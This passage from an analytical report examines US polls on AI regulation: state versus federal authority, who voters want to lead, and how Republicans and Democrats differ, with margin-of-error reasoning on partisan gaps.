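AIPI adds the 50 percent who chose the middle option to the 20 percent who would let states set their own rules, and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. It describes the 20 percent as wanting states to set their own rules indefinitely, although the option didn't include the word "indefinitely". TechNet could just as easily add the same 50 percent to the 16 percent who would bar state regulation now, and conclude that 66 percent want state authority to end once Congress acts.

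If that second reading were right, about two-thirds of voters should accept a national law that left no room for state additions. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) tested almost exactly this in November 2025. It found that 34 percent wanted a single national standard that states could not go beyond, 53 percent wanted a minimum federal standard that states could add to, and 13 percent weren't sure. When asked next about a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies, 31 percent thought it would make sense to prevent states from regulating, and 56 percent would still let them add rules.

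Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, had led a campaign against preemption, and its questionnaire leaned in the opposite direction from TechNet's. Before these two questions, respondents read about Republican efforts to pass preemption through the defense bill, including a Democratic argument that the provision was unpopular. The number of respondents had also fallen from 2,257 to about 1,500. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but slanted questions could explain the whole gap only if they cut support for a single standard roughly in half. TechNet's longer series of arguments moved its own result by only five points.

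A better explanation is that AIPI's list lacked an option for federal and state rules together. People who wanted both had to choose another option, and letting states act "until" Congress does may have seemed close enough. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73 percent said that the states and the federal government should both regulate AI.

The view "states until Congress acts" explains why voters can favor national rules and still oppose a ban on state rules with no federal replacement. It doesn't show that they would accept preemption as soon as Congress passes any AI law. Voters might accept a strong federal law in exchange for ending state regulation, but none of these pollsters described such a law. Demand Progress came closest, and it mentioned only transparency.

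### Who should lead

Results on who should lead AI regulation also depend on how many answers people can give. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose only one regulator. Balara reports that 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first partly because Fox divided government into three options, which together drew 61 percent.

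In a May 2026 Fox poll, voters could rate each body separately. About half thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, about half said the same of the tech industry, and 39 percent said so of state governments (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Support for a major federal role can therefore reach about half even though only about a third would choose Congress or the president as the sole regulator.

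The industry's strong showing is surprising, because 82 percent of voters in the 2023 AIPI poll didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI. Voters may see responsibility and trust as different things, since someone can think that companies ought to make their products safe and also want them to be forced to. When Demand Progress asked whether developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models or decide for themselves whether the models were safe enough, 86 percent chose the standards and 7 percent chose to leave it to the developers.

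In November 2025, TechNet asked who should decide on AI laws but did not offer the states or the industry as options. Forty-nine percent chose Congress and 17 percent chose the president. The question came after a long series of items in favor of national rules.

More people chose the federal government than the states in both Fox polls and in Annenberg's, but many of Annenberg's respondents were unsure, so that lead is less secure than it looks. In Annenberg's poll, uncertainty was highest among people who had not used AI in the past month, with 42 percent having no view on who should lead and 38 percent choosing the federal government. Among heavy users, 28 percent were unsure and 57 percent chose the federal government. Annenberg did not repeat the question in its summer survey.

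## Where Republicans and Democrats differ

Most Republicans and most Democrats want AI regulated, and they support many specific proposals about equally. They differ much more over whether the government has done enough and whether it can regulate well. Their answers to those questions probably depend as much on their opinion of the president as on their opinion of AI.

Polls differ on the size and direction of the partisan gap. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) calls the partisan differences in its June 2026 poll "negligible." A few months earlier, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found Democrats far more likely than Republicans to want more regulation. In a February 2026 Vanderbilt University poll, Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*.

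The party gap in this table is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans, so it is negative when Republicans are more supportive.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | +13 |
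| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | +9 |
| Pew, in McClain and colleagues, 2024 | Worry more that government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 64% | 55% | +9 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| Vanderbilt, in Axios, February 2026 | Favor regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 |

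The AI Policy Institute puts the widest party gap in its study at 11 points, on export controls, but its data include wider gaps. In the same report, 63 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans would bar a local data center that had no AI-specific rules, a gap of 14 points. In the institute's *AI Crosstabs*, which break down every answer by party, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems over no regulation, a gap of 17 points.

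### Which gaps could be due to chance

A party gap compares two subgroups, so its margin of error combines the uncertainty in both:

1.96 × √(d × (p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂))

Here p₁ and n₁ are the share and number of Democrats, p₂ and n₂ are the same for Republicans, and d is the design effect from weighting.

AIPI's five-point gap on mandatory standards (82% of Democrats, 77% of Republicans) comes from a sample of 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. With the design effect of 1.85 that AIPI's overall margin of error implies, the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in the Republicans' direction to 13 in the Democrats'. That range includes zero, but it also includes a gap as large as Navigator's, so calling the gap "negligible" is too strong.

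Annenberg interviewed 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans, with a design effect of 1.68. The same calculation gives a margin of error of 7 points for its 24-point gap between the parties, so the true gap is very likely between 17 and 31 points. The 19-point difference between Annenberg's gap and AIPI's is also too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error for that difference is about 11 points.

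Vanderbilt's result is weaker evidence of Republican enthusiasm than it looks. The poll's overall margin of error is 3.5 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.3. With that design effect, even if the 1,032 respondents had divided evenly between the parties, the margin of error on the gap between Republicans and Democrats would be about 7 points. The question may also have been broader than AI, since the Daily Record's *VU Unity Poll* describes the result as support for "technology regulation."

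Annenberg, unlike AIPI, counts independents who lean toward a party with that party, but this explains little of the difference between their results. AIPI also reports results by 2024 vote, which groups many independents with one side or the other. Mandatory standards were supported by 83 percent of Harris voters and 74 percent of Trump voters, a gap of 9 points, compared with 5 by party. The 9-point gap is just outside AIPI's margin of error but still far smaller than Annenberg's 24-point gap.

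### Judging the government or choosing a policy

A better explanation is that Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, while AIPI asked them to choose a policy. Democrats have a reason to criticize the Trump administration's record and Republicans have a reason to defend it, whatever they think about AI.

*Trump and AI*, a September 2026 online poll, asked the same 1,007 likely voters about Trump's handling of AI policy and whether they put safety or innovation first, so the party gaps on the two questions can be compared directly. Eighty-six percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 68 points. Eighty percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, a gap of 7 points.

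Annenberg's spring survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have regulated AI better than Trump. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would. The gap was 65 points on this question, which named two politicians, but only 24 points among the same respondents on whether the government had done too little.

Even mentioning the administration in a question may affect the answers. In one question, AIPI told respondents that White House officials were considering a formal safety review of advanced models, and 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans supported such a review. In another, AIPI attributed a similar idea only to "other officials" and compared it to the government's review of new drugs. This time, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans chose it over light-touch oversight. Some Democrats may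 have been reacting to the mention of the White House, but the drug comparison and the different answer options could also have raised their support.

Opinion of the president can't explain the whole party gap, however. When Pew asked its question in 2024, Joe Biden was president, and Democrats were still 9 points more likely than Republicans to worry that regulation would not go far enough. Some of them may have been thinking of a second Trump term, but a modest difference in how much regulation each party wants would also fit the smaller gaps in the Gallup and Navigator polls.

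Some specific policies divide the parties too, especially when they touch on an older disagreement. In a Fox News poll in May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. In the same poll, the parties were only 6 points apart on whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public over promoting innovation.

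But the gap can close even on international rules. When the Program for Public Consultation asked about a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire autonomously, with a UN agency to enforce it, 77 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans supported it. In the same survey, which first briefed respondents on arguments from both sides, 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats supported government tests of decision-making programs.

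### Confidence in the regulator

Between 2024 and 2026 the parties switched places on whether they trusted the government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the shares of people with little or no confidence:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
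| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

The change of president is the most likely cause of the shift in each party's confidence. Pew conducted its first survey under Biden and its second 13 months into Trump's term, and each party was less confident when the other held the White House. The overall share of people lacking confidence rose only from 62 to 67 percent because Republicans' growing confidence offset part of the Democrats' loss.

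The timing supports this explanation. In a separate Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The question was worded differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the parties had apparently switched positions within months of the election. A change in attitudes toward the technology itself would probably have taken longer.

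The president may not be the only cause, since Democrats also lost confidence in AI companies while Republicans gained it. The gap between the parties moved by 29 points on government and by 13 points on companies. If the movement on companies reflects a general change in how each party feels about AI, the remaining 16 points or so concern the government specifically. That figure probably understates the president's effect, because Trump's support for the industry may have influenced how people see the companies.

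Democrats still have some trust in governments to regulate AI. In the March 2025 survey, 54 percent of them trusted the European Union to regulate it effectively, 18 points more than trusted the United States. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

Lack of confidence in the government is a poor measure of opposition to rules. In February 2026, when Annenberg and Pew were both interviewing, 77 percent of Democrats thought the government had done too little and 74 percent doubted that it could regulate AI effectively. If both polls describe the same population, at least half of Democrats wanted the government to do more and also doubted that it could regulate well.

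For Congress, the design of a law could matter more than its strictness. In AIPI's poll, 56 percent of Democrats supported the tests of advanced models that the federal government had been arranging with AI companies, while 67 percent supported establishing in law the office that does such testing. Among Republicans, 65 percent supported the testing and 66 percent supported the law. One plausible reason more Democrats supported the law than the testing is that a permanent office would depend less on Trump, but AIPI didn't ask people for their reasons.

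### Divisions among Republicans

Republican voters are divided over how much risk to accept to stay ahead of China on AI. POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports a May poll that separated Trump voters who identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from those who don't. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 54 percent would make sure AI is safe and well regulated even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42 percent choosing safety and 42 percent choosing to beat China even with fewer safeguards.

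In Gallup's 2025 survey, by contrast, 79 percent of Republicans would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup's question didn't mention China, which may explain much of the difference. In 2024, the conservative America's New Majority Project found that 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats preferred policies that limited rapid AI development. It also found that the prospect of China taking the lead could weaken that support. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September POLITICO poll in which Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize a lead over other countries.

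Few Republicans oppose all AI regulation. In POLITICO's May poll, 13 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles whose details companies would work out. Companies could easily accept the second option, so the combined figure doesn't show that most Trump voters want strict rules.

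Republicans tend to support proposals about national security more than Democrats do. In AIPI's poll, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. Republicans were also more supportive of national security testing (65 to 56 percent) and cybersecurity requirements (71 to 65 percent). Only the gap on export controls is larger than its margin of error, which is about 9 points.

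Even that result is weaker when respondents are grouped by 2024 vote. 66 percent of Trump voters and 64 percent of Harris voters supported export controls, and the gaps on testing and cybersecurity shrink to one point. A Republican sponsor could reasonably present an AI bill as a security measure, but AIPI's poll is weak evidence that Trump voters care more about such measures than Harris voters do.

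### Will AI become a partisan issue?

Some evidence suggests that the parties are moving apart. According to Anderson and Bishop, Republicans were more likely than Democrats in 2021 and 2023 to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50 and 51 percent, because Republicans had become less concerned and Democrats more so. This may have been the point where the two trends crossed. In October 2026 Navigator Research found that 46 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI.

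Many Republicans also haven't decided what they think of the president's AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 percent weren't sure. People often follow their party's leaders on subjects they haven't thought much about. If Trump campaigned hard against AI regulation, some of that 42 percent would probably follow him.

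When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its question in June and July 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. Both figures had risen slightly since the spring, and the gap between the parties had narrowed from 24 points to 22. Opposition to local data centers rose much faster, from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans.

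Republican politicians are also divided over AI regulation, so Republican voters who want it can find prominent Republicans who agree. POLITICO reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws, and that the Trump administration fought an AI safety bill sponsored by a Republican legislator in Utah.

On the Annenberg Public Policy Center's question about Harris, the partisan gap on AI was 65 points, the smallest of the eight issues tested. Annenberg presents this as further evidence that AI is less polarized than other issues, but the full results in its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) show a nearly identical gap of 66 points on lowering prescription drug costs. AI did have the largest share of people who thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same, at 24 percent, compared with 19 percent on drug costs.

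Neither party has a secure advantage on AI. In December 2025, Cousens and colleagues found that 23 percent of voters trusted Democrats more to handle it and 25 percent trusted Republicans more, while most trusted neither or didn't know. Polls published a week apart in September 2026 had opposite results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a significant Democratic lead. In the Associated Press-NORC poll published that October, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's performance on AI, but few thought either party had the advantage (Ortutay and Sanders).
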